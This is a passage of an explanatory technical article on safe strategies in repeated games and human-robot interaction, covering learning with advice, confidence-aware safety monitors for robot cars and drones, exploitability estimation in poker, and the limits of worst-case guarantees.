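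A simulator avoids this because the agent can restart it before each test. If a test takes 10 rounds and the agent needs 20 tests, testing on the simulator takes 200 rounds, while the general limit for a learner that cannot be restarted is 10²⁰. Handina and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of rounds is enough if the simulator has low regret and leads to nearly the right Stackelberg strategy. These are strong conditions, and the agent may not know whether its simulator meets them.

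In a game with two moves per player, the agent can check the advice it is given. In one example, the agent's first move always earns 0, and its second earns 1 if the learner chooses its own first move and −10 otherwise. The learner chooses its first move as long as the agent plays its own first move at least two thirds of the time. The Stackelberg strategy is to play it two thirds of the time, which earns 1/3 a round. If the advice is to play it 70 per cent of the time, the agent still earns 0.3, but if the advice is 64 per cent, the learner switches to its second move and the agent earns −3.6.

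The agent tests frequencies slightly above and below the advised one. If the learner responds differently to the two, the true threshold lies between them, and the agent plays whichever tested strategy earned more. Otherwise, it ignores the advice and uses a no-regret algorithm. In two-move games, this gives the agent a near-Stackelberg payoff when the advice is good and no regret when it is bad, as long as the learner also has low regret over shorter stretches of the match.

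### Why both guarantees are impossible in general

Theorem 3.13 shows that no algorithm can achieve both guarantees in every game and against every no-regret learner. The proof compares two situations that the agent cannot tell apart.

In the first case, the advice is correct, but whenever the agent plays the Stackelberg strategy, the learner responds with the wrong move, as if it had different payoffs. In the second case, the learner really has those different payoffs, so its response is sincere. The advice is then wrong, and the agent would do better with another strategy.

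The agent has to decide how long to follow the advice. If it does so for a fixed share of the match, it has large regret in the second situation. If it stops sooner, it misses the Stackelberg payoff in the first, because the learner there needs to bluff only until the agent stops. The bluff takes a vanishing share of the match, so the learner still has no regret overall.

In the one-shot games of Li and colleagues, an agent could reduce its risk by accepting some missed opportunity. Here, the learner can use the agent's caution to make it abandon good advice. The proof requires the learner to keep its regret low but not to profit from doing this, so an opponent might have no reason to behave this way.

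A learner with low regret over every stretch of φ rounds cannot bluff for so long. But in some games, confirming the advice takes on the order of

φ × agent's moves × learner's moves

rounds, which is as long as finding the Stackelberg strategy without advice.

Handina and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. The agent must know φ and an upper limit on the learner's regret in each stretch. It then proceeds as follows:

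1. It plays a no-regret algorithm for φ rounds.
2. It plays the advised strategy for φ rounds. If this earned more by a set margin, it follows the advice for the rest of the match.
3. Otherwise, it plays the no-regret algorithm for another φ rounds and compares again. It then commits to the advice if the advice still leads by the margin, and to the algorithm if not.

The third step is necessary because trying the advice may have changed how the learner plays, so the agent might not get its earlier payoff back.

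The agent's expected total is at least what it would earn in some approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which neither side could gain much by switching to a single fixed move. With some learners and some advice, it earns strictly more. In simulations based on the elephant data from Hwange National Park, the ranger gained from correct advice and returned to no-regret play when the advice was to guard only the busiest square. But the equilibrium may be a poor one for the agent. In one equilibrium of Chicken, the agent always swerves and the opponent always goes straight, so the agent gets −1 a round, the same as its worst-case default.

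## How do robots apply the idea around people?

Two drivers who meet at a junction are in something close to a game of Chicken, and neither wants to crash. A robot that assumes the worst of people is therefore usually wrong about them. But good results in later encounters cannot make up for a collision, so designers often keep a worst-case default and try to relax it when a person behaves predictably.

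### The worst-case monitor

The default is often a safety monitor, a program that runs alongside the robot's ordinary planner. The planner steers until the robot is about to enter a state from which a person could force a collision. The monitor then takes over and steers away.

To find these states, designers treat the encounter as a zero-sum game over distance. For each combination of positions, speeds and headings x, they compute

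V(x) = [closest distance between robot and person within a time limit] − [distance that counts as a collision],

where the robot steers to make V as large as possible and the person moves to make it as small as possible. The states with V(x) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube. If the robot stays outside the tube, it can avoid a collision within the time limit whatever the person does. *DualShield* (2026), a planner for self-driving cars, still uses an unsafe set of this kind, computed against the worst manoeuvres of a human driver.

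The monitor often intervenes unnecessarily. A driver approaching a roundabout could in theory speed up and swerve into a merging robot car, so the robot brakes, swerves or gives up on merging even when the driver is slowing to let it in. In a crowd, the robot may not move at all.

A simpler and even stricter method keeps the robot out of every place the person could reach, ignoring the robot's ability to react later. In three seconds, someone walking at 1.42 metres per second can reach any point in a circle of about 57 square metres. Lu, Bui and colleagues tested a robot in a room of 52 square metres (*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, 2026). In a room that size, the stricter method could leave the robot almost nowhere to go, even with only one person walking.

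### Removing unlikely actions

In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) keep the zero-sum calculation but leave out human actions that are very unlikely under a model of the driver.

The model gives the driver a payoff for speed, comfort, staying on course, making progress and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded driving. The driver can have one of two roles. A follower responds to what the robot plans to do, while a leader chooses a movement and expects the robot to respond. In either role,

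probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(β × driver's total payoff from it).

Damer and Gini used the same formula for self-interested opponents. Here β measures how well the model fits the driver, and can be any number from 0 up. If yielding is worth 0.5 more to a driver than pushing ahead, then yielding is about 22,000 times as likely as pushing ahead at β = 20, 1.6 times as likely at β = 1, and almost equally likely at β = 0.1.

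The robot repeats these steps as it drives:

1. It considers six explanations of the driver's behaviour, which combine the two roles with β values of 0.1, 1 and 20. It updates the probability of each according to how well it explains the driver's recent movements.
2. It averages the six predictions of what the driver will do next, weighted by those probabilities.
3. It discards every future trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less.
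4. It finds the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate in the remaining trajectories, and looks up the tube for those limits in a collection computed in advance.

If the driver slows to let the robot in, the follower role with a high β becomes the most probable explanation. The robot then keeps only the trajectories in which the driver makes room, so the tube shrinks. If the driver does something that neither role predicts, most of the probability moves to β = 0.1. All trajectories are then about equally likely, so the robot guards against the full range again.

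This return to the full range depends on the threshold. With more than 1,000 equally likely sampled trajectories, each would have a probability below the 0.001 threshold, and the robot would discard them all.

### The driving experiments

Tian and colleagues simulated three kinds of driver at a roundabout and in highway lane changes, with 20 interactions per test. The override rate measures how often the safety controller was in control. The last column gives the improvement in the robot's own payoff, which rewards efficient driving.

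| Scenario | Simulated driver | Override rate, all actions | Override rate, likely actions | Improvement in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout | Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Roundabout | Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Highway | Follows the model | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Highway | Follows it imperfectly | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
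| Highway | Distracted, ignores the robot | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

The restricted monitor intervened far less than the full monitor with drivers who fitted the model, and almost as often with drivers who did not. No collisions occurred with either monitor, but each test had only 20 interactions, so a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent is consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence.

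Two further tests at the roundabout examined parts of the method separately. In the first, the robot estimated the driver's role but always trusted the model. Its override rate was only 11.3, but it collided with the distracted driver in 25 per cent of interactions. In the second, the robot estimated its confidence but used a model of drivers who ignore the robot. This model fitted badly when the driver did react, so the robot fell back on the full set of actions. It had no collisions, but the poor model made it inefficient, with an override rate of 24.7, slightly higher than the full monitor's.

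Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The restricted tube was smaller than the full one, and the recorded drivers entered it less often, though they still did so sometimes. The drivers were less cautious than even a tube computed in hindsight from the other car's actual motion would require. A replay can show when a monitor would have intervened, but not how the other driver would have reacted to the intervention.

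### People on foot

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea of using β to measure fit. Their small quadcopter shared a room with a walking person and assumed the person was heading for a known goal. When the person strayed from the expected path, β fell and the predicted positions spread out.

The quadcopter rejected any plan with a collision probability above 1 per cent at any single moment. This test can underestimate a plan's total risk. A plan with a 0.9 per cent risk at each of five moments would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 4.5 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

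They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the quadcopter flying around them, with β either estimated or fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill the robot did not know about, the version that estimated β generally kept further away and arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal the robot did not know, that version kept a similar distance and arrived several seconds sooner.

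Lu and colleagues made these predictions much faster by running 8,192 simulated walks in parallel on a graphics processor. They could update the prediction for one person 125 times a second, and for five people 11 times a second. But the robot was too cautious around several people because the predictions filled most of the free space. The researchers therefore assumed that anyone the camera detected as stationary would not move fast. This frees space for the robot, but someone standing still can start moving suddenly. The researchers also saw near misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and differences between the model and people's behaviour. People often changed course in response to the robot, which made them harder to predict.

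### What the guarantee covers

When p is below 1, a restricted Nash response always gives a disastrous move some weight. Suppose merging now saves a robot car 2 seconds, and a collision is as bad as losing 100,000 seconds. If the other driver follows the model with probability p and otherwise forces a collision, merging is worthwhile only when

p × 2 > (1 − p) × 100,000,

which requires p to be above 0.99998. The restricted monitor makes no such calculation. Once it discards an action, that action has no effect on the robot's plan, however bad the result would be.

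The robot's confidence in its model of the person changes which actions it guards against, so the guarantee holds only while the person keeps to those actions. Wang and colleagues' guarantee has a similar condition, whereas a certified poker strategy keeps its expected loss within the budget even if the opponent's play suddenly changes.

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that keeps, for each nearby car, a set of accelerations the driver seems likely to use. It enlarges the set whenever the driver uses an acceleration outside it. The planner then computes an efficient trajectory and a backup that avoids everywhere the other car could go using those accelerations. Both trajectories begin with the same few steps, so the autonomous car can still switch to the backup after taking them.

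For continuous driving, the safety proof requires each driver to stay within the learned set for the whole planning horizon, which was four seconds in the simulations. A driver who has always braked gently but suddenly brakes hard violates that condition.

The results were still good in simulated traffic:

| Planner | Collision rate | Smallest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts a single prediction | 27.27% | 0.31 m | 19.86 m/s |
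| Fixed worst-case set | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.75 m/s |
| Learned set with backup | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.31 m/s |

The learned set recovered most of the speed lost with the worst-case planner. The test may have been small, since 3 collisions in 11 runs would give the collision rate of 27.27 per cent. The "worst case" also limited other drivers to accelerating or braking at no more than 3 m/s², although the planner's own car could use 5 m/s².

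*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) takes another approach for a robot arm. It replaces the set of all positions a person could reach with smaller regions that should contain the person's future joint positions with a chosen confidence. The arm starts a new movement only if it cannot touch those regions during that movement. Otherwise, it continues with the last movement that passed this check. At 99 per cent confidence, the regions could still miss the person about one time in a hundred.

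### When a predictable driver brakes suddenly

Suppose a robot car is 15 metres behind another car, and both are travelling at 20 m/s. The driver in front can brake at 8 m/s² and the robot at 6 m/s². The driver needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, and the robot needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres. If the robot starts braking t seconds after the driver, the gap it needs is

33.3 − 25 + 20t = 8.3 + 20t metres.

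It can therefore stop in time if it reacts within a third of a second. A monitor that guards against hard braking from the start can react that quickly, but one that has learned to expect that the driver won't brake hard may not.

Suppose the monitor observes the driver ten times a second and considers two possibilities, that the model fits the driver or that it doesn't. If the model fits, the driver holds a steady speed with probability 0.8 and brakes hard with probability 0.01. If it doesn't fit, each of five possible actions has probability 0.2. The monitor averages each action's probability across the two cases, weighted by its confidence in each, and guards against any action that averages at least 0.05. It therefore stops guarding against hard braking once it is more than 79 per cent confident in the model.

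Each observation of steady speed multiplies the odds in favour of the model by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each observation of hard braking divides them by 0.2/0.01 = 20. If the odds start even, one second of steady driving raises them to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. After four observations of hard braking, the monitor still assigns the model a probability of 87 per cent. It guards against hard braking again only after the fifth. The table assumes that the monitor does not intervene before then and brakes fully as soon as it does.

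| How the monitor treats old evidence | Steady driving beforehand | Delay | Gap needed | Result from 15 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of it | 1 second | 0.5 s | 18.3 m | Hits the car at 6.3 m/s |
| Keeps all of it | 2 seconds | 0.9 s | 26.3 m | Hits the car at 9.9 m/s |
| Lets it fade | 2 seconds | 0.1 s | 10.3 m | Stops 4.7 m behind |

The longer the driver behaves predictably, the longer the monitor takes to detect the change. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by giving old evidence less weight. In the last row, the monitor mixes a tenth of its original belief into its current one before each observation. Its confidence then levels off at about 98 per cent, and a single observation of hard braking reduces it to 42 per cent.

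Forgetting causes more false alarms. The model gives hard braking a probability of 1 in 100 at each observation, so if observations were independent, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds even if the model were right. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as the problem of detecting a change as quickly as possible within a limit on false alarms, where a stricter limit often delays detection. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that the usual metrics for such detectors measure accuracy but not delay.

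Delay matters more at higher speeds. A person walking at 1.42 m/s and a robot moving towards them at 1 m/s get 0.24 metres closer in a tenth of a second. At road speeds the distances are much larger. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) simulated a car approaching an intersection at 21 m/s. In one case, a recorded driver made an unexpected U-turn from the rightmost lane. In the other, a driver failed to wait at a stop sign. The table shows how far the car was from its stop line when it detected a possible collision.

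| Case | With a confidence estimate | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.46 m, stopped safely | 10.49 m, crashed |
| Stop sign | 47.8 m, stopped safely | 5.83 m, crashed |

In the U-turn case, the confidence estimate gave the car about two more seconds. Even at its maximum braking of 10 m/s², the car needed 22 metres to stop.

Nakamura and Bansal chose two situations that their prediction model was likely to get wrong, and adjusted the lowest confidence setting by hand until the car was safe in both. Even at that setting, the car guarded against only some of the possible values of each control, such as acceleration. According to the original model, the range it covered for each control had only about a 41 per cent chance of containing the driver's action.

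Even immediate detection may be too late if the robot is already too close. At a gap of 5 metres, the robot car in the example would hit the car in front even if both braked at the same instant. A monitor that guards only against gentle braking would allow that gap, while one that guards against hard braking would not. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that switching controllers cannot bring a vehicle back to safety once no available control can. Switching back to guarding against every action therefore restores the worst-case guarantee only if the robot is still outside the full tube at that moment.

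## When does the worst-case guarantee itself fail?

A robot car that guards against everything a human driver might do still relies on a model of its own brakes. In the earlier example, the robot could brake at 6 m/s² and needed a gap of 8.3 metres to the car in front if it reacted at once. If worn tyres reduce its braking to 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop instead of 33.3, and the gap it needs grows to 25 metres. From 15 metres, it hits the car in front however quickly it reacts. The guarantee fails because the monitor calculated the floor using the wrong braking rate, even though the robot made no mistake about the driver.

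### One wrong payoff

The same thing can happen in a game with four payoffs. An agent that plays each side half the time in matching pennies expects to earn zero on average against any opponent. Suppose it has one payoff wrong, and playing heads against tails really costs 3 units instead of 1:

| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays heads | 1 | −3 (the agent believes −1) |
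| Agent plays tails | −1 | 1 |

An opponent who always plays tails now holds the agent to an average of 1/2 × (−3) + 1/2 × 1 = −1 a round, which is 1 below the stated floor. If the agent had computed its strategy from the correct payoffs, it would play heads a third of the time and lose 1/3 a round on average against either move. Its supposedly safe strategy has an exploitability of 2/3, the difference between these two losses.

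If no payoff is off by more than e, the real guaranteed payoff is at most e below the stated one, because averaging payoffs cannot increase the error. The real game value may also be up to e higher than the agent calculated, so exploitability can exceed the calculated figure by up to 2e. These limits also apply to ε-safe and certified strategies. A checker that used the wrong payoff table would certify the agent's strategy as having zero exploitability.

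Here the agent learns of its mistake the first time it loses 3 units. A wrong probability is harder to notice, because no single outcome contradicts it.

### Planning with a wrong model of the environment

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies errors of this kind for a single decision-maker. A transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The paper calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If one model is the agent's and the other describes reality, the agent can prefer the policy that is actually worse.

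Such reversals are almost unavoidable. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, a wrong model avoids reversals only if it ranks all policies in their true order or makes them all look equally good. Reversals remain almost unavoidable even if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take one particular action in each state.

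The proof looks at small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two values always rise and fall together, so the models agree on every ranking.

A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before a large one becomes possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Let d be the most by which the two models can disagree about the probability of any set of next states. The models cannot rank two policies in opposite orders by more than c each if

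h ≤ [(1 + c) + √((1 − c)² + 4c/d)]/2.

The right-hand side is the safe horizon. It comes from an existing result, the simulation lemma, which limits how much the value of any one policy can differ between the models:

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)d).

If the models ranked two policies in opposite orders, each by more than c, the two gaps would add up to more than 2c. The errors on the two policies can account for at most 2B of that sum, so the models cannot disagree in this way when B ≤ c. Solving B = c for h gives the formula.

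With c = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when d is 0.01 and 101 steps when d is 0.0001, so a model that is a hundred times as accurate lets the agent plan only about nine times as far ahead.

An example from the proof shows that the limit cannot be improved. A machine yields a reward of 1 per step while it works and nothing once it breaks. One action is harmless and the other breaks the machine with probability 0.01, but the agent's model swaps the two. At an effective horizon of 100, the harmless action is worth 100 and the other about 50. The agent chooses the harmful action and loses about half of the available reward, even though its model's next-step probabilities are off by at most one percentage point.

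The limit B also applies to a two-player game in which both sides see the state, because it holds for each pair of strategies separately. At the same horizon and error, a worst-case floor could be too high by almost 50. One remedy mentioned in the paper is to plan for the worst transition model in a set of possible ones. This gives a lower floor, which holds only if the set contains the real environment.

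### A default that is only nearly an equilibrium

Even with the right rules, an agent in a large game has only an approximate equilibrium to fall back on. This is a problem for the rule "risk what you've won in expectation", which starts with a budget of zero and so permits only strategies with zero exploitability, and the agent has none. If it plays its default anyway and the opponent exploits it, the budget falls below zero in the first round.

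Jeary and Turrini update the budget k in the same way, but compare each round's payoff with v′, the default strategy's worst-case payoff, instead of the game value v. They prove that the agent's expected total payoff over T rounds is at least T × v′, a property they call prime-safety.

If the default strategy has an exploitability of e, it guarantees only v′ = v − e per round, where v is the game value. Even when an opponent makes no mistakes and holds the agent to exactly v, the budget k grows by e each round, and the agent can then put that amount at risk. Over T rounds, its total expected loss relative to the game value can therefore reach T × e, whereas with an exact equilibrium it would be zero.

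Jeary and Turrini tested this in two enlarged versions of Kuhn poker, one with six cards and one with four bet sizes. They solved smaller versions of each game and extended the solutions to the full versions. The agent always played first, which is a disadvantage, so even perfect play has a negative worst-case payoff. The entries are average payoffs per hand over matches of 1,000 hands. The switching opponent played at random for 100 hands, then a best response.

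| Default solved for | Worst case v′ | Random opponent, default only | Random opponent, exploiting | Switching opponent, default only | Switching opponent, exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six cards | −0.061 | 0.141 | 0.270 | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| Three cards | −0.098 | 0.036 | 0.481 | −0.085 | −0.047 |
| All four bet sizes | −0.056 | 0.239 | 0.583 | −0.018 | 0.002 |
| One bet size | −0.297 | 0.432 | 0.662 | −0.223 | −0.155 |

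Exploitation improved every result in the table. Against the random opponent, the agent with the crude three-card default earned far more than the one with the accurate default, probably because its lower guaranteed payoff let it take larger risks. With the one-bet default, the agent can fall about 242 units below the game value over 1,000 hands without violating the guarantee, and it did much worse against the switching opponent than the agent with the accurate default.

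The rule also needs the true v′, which the agent can find only by computing the best reply to its default in the real game.

### Exploitability in the simplified game and in the real one

Nobody could compute a best response in heads-up limit hold'em until Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) sped up the calculation in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. The game has 9.17 × 10^17 states, and visiting each one would take ten years at three billion states per second. Their program follows only what both players can see and evaluates all of a player's possible hands together at each point. It also sorts hands by strength to speed up showdowns and treats equivalent suits as one. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent parts, which 72 processors finished in just over a day.

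They measured seven programs from the 2010 computer poker competition. The table shows five of them, in millibets per hand.

| Program | Result against the top-ranked program | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper (top-ranked) | – | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Hyperborean and Rockhopper almost tied when they played each other, even though Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable, so match results are weak evidence of how well a strategy does in the worst case.

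Figures from a simplified game can mislead in the same way. In 2009, Johanson and Bowling could solve their abstract game to within 3 millibets of equilibrium, and their near copy of Orange was exploitable for 28 millibets in that game. Orange itself was exploitable for 227 millibets in the full game. That is about eight times as much, though the comparison is inexact because the two strategies came from different abstractions. The 100-millibet target for the restricted Nash responses of 2007 was also measured in an abstract game, so it did not guarantee a limit on losses in real hold'em.

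A strategy that is less exploitable than another in the abstract game can be more exploitable in the full game. Orange is an equilibrium for altered payoffs, so in the abstract game with normal payoffs it should be more exploitable than Pink, an ordinary equilibrium strategy from an abstraction of the same size. In the full game, however, Pink was more exploitable, at 235. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may hide some of the errors that abstraction causes.

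Solving an abstract game more precisely can also make the strategy worse. As CFR ran longer, exploitability in the abstract game kept falling, but exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, which the researchers call a form of overfitting. Larger abstractions did help in their tests, where each method of grouping hands produced less exploitable strategies as the number of groups grew. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) explains that grouping matters because the agent must play all hands in a group identically, so a poor grouping raises exploitability.

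### Searching for the worst opponent

No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an opponent that looks only one action ahead. It has access to the strategy it is testing, so after each action it can compute the exact probability of each hidden hand. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand.

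This opponent plays by the rules, so on average it cannot win more than a perfect best response would, and its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. Even by this lower bound, every competition program tested was far more exploitable than folding every hand. The best programs of 2016 had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other, but they were exploitable for several big blinds per hand.

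The test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so it can prove that a strategy is unsafe but not that it is safe. The size of the bound depends on how the tester searches. With the competition's stacks, a player who always calls is exploitable for about 50 big blinds a hand. The one-step opponent won 34 when it could bet in every round, 49 when it had to wait until the third round to bet, and nothing when it could only fold or call. A designer with a limit of 40 would have rejected the always-calling strategy after the second test but wrongly accepted it after the first or third.

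In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) replaced the poker-specific shortcut with a neural network that uses search to learn to beat a fixed strategy. In Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, this method found between 86 and 99.6 per cent of the true exploitability. The comparison below is for no-limit hold'em with a limited choice of bets, against simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate.

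| Strategy under test | Found by the learned opponent | Found by the one-step opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 69% | 99.1% |
| Random actions | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Neither tester is better in every case, so a designer cannot correct the bound by adding a fixed percentage. In chess, the learned opponent found no weakness in an AlphaZero-style program that had trained for long enough. This was weak evidence that the program was safe, since it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the learned opponent never won early in its own training and so had nothing to learn from.

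In Go, the learned opponent beat a strong program by getting it to pass while stones that looked captured were still on the board. Human players would have removed those stones and given the program the win, but most computer Go systems count them when scoring. The program had misjudged positions under the rules it was playing by.

Newer estimators of exploitability run several searches for a best response. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which covers systems of thousands of agents, produces three best responses by different methods and reports the highest gain. This gives a tighter estimate, but the paper still describes it as a lower bound. For many large games, only match results are available. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) describes a program that learns a simplified model of the game from recorded play and plans with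 it. In small games, with a large enough model, its strategies were less exploitable than those of a network trained alongside it. In large games, it won up to 80 per cent of its matches against that network, but this result does not establish a worst-case guarantee.

### How much can a safe agent lose?

Even if every assumption so far holds and the agent's expected payoff never falls below its floor, the agent can still lose heavily, because the floor applies only to the expected payoff. In limit hold'em, the standard deviation is about 6,000 millibets (6 small bets) a hand. Over N hands, the standard deviation is about 6,000/√N millibets for the average per hand and 6√N small bets for the total.

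An agent with an expected payoff of zero loses at least the amount shown in the table one time in twenty. The amounts come from the normal approximation, which multiplies the standard deviation by 1.645.

| Hands | Average loss per hand (millibets) | Total loss (small bets) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 987 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 312 | 312 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 987 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 9,870 |

Even when its worst-case guarantee holds, an unlucky agent can do worse over 100 hands than a player who folds every hand. As the match goes on, the average loss per hand shrinks, but the total loss that luck can cause keeps growing.

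A long losing run is also poor evidence that the guarantee has failed, because the agent may just be unlucky. If an agent with a safety budget of 100 millibets a hand is losing 150, it takes about 39,000 hands before the results alone make bad luck unlikely at the same one-in-twenty level. That is about 195 hours of play at 200 hands an hour.

A player with limited money may not last that long. If an agent breaks even on average and keeps playing an opponent with unlimited funds, it eventually goes broke. If it wins on average, the chance that it ever loses its bankroll is roughly

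exp(−2 × average win per hand × bankroll / variance per hand).

An agent that wins 50 millibets a hand, a strong player's rate, and starts with 500 small bets has about a 25 per cent chance of going broke. Halving the stakes doubles the number of bets in its bankroll and cuts that chance to about 6 per cent, but also halves the winnings. The agent can also set a firm limit on its loss by leaving while it can still afford the most expensive possible hand.

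Neither remedy works if a single bad outcome is fatal. In the earlier game of Chicken, an agent that goes straight 10 per cent of the time stays within a safety budget of 0.9, but against an opponent who always goes straight, it crashes about once in ten rounds. Raising the penalty for a crash from 10 to 100,000 makes crashes rarer but doesn't rule them out, because the agent can still go straight about once in 111,000 rounds on the same budget. An agent that cannot survive a crash has to swerve every time, whatever its model predicts.
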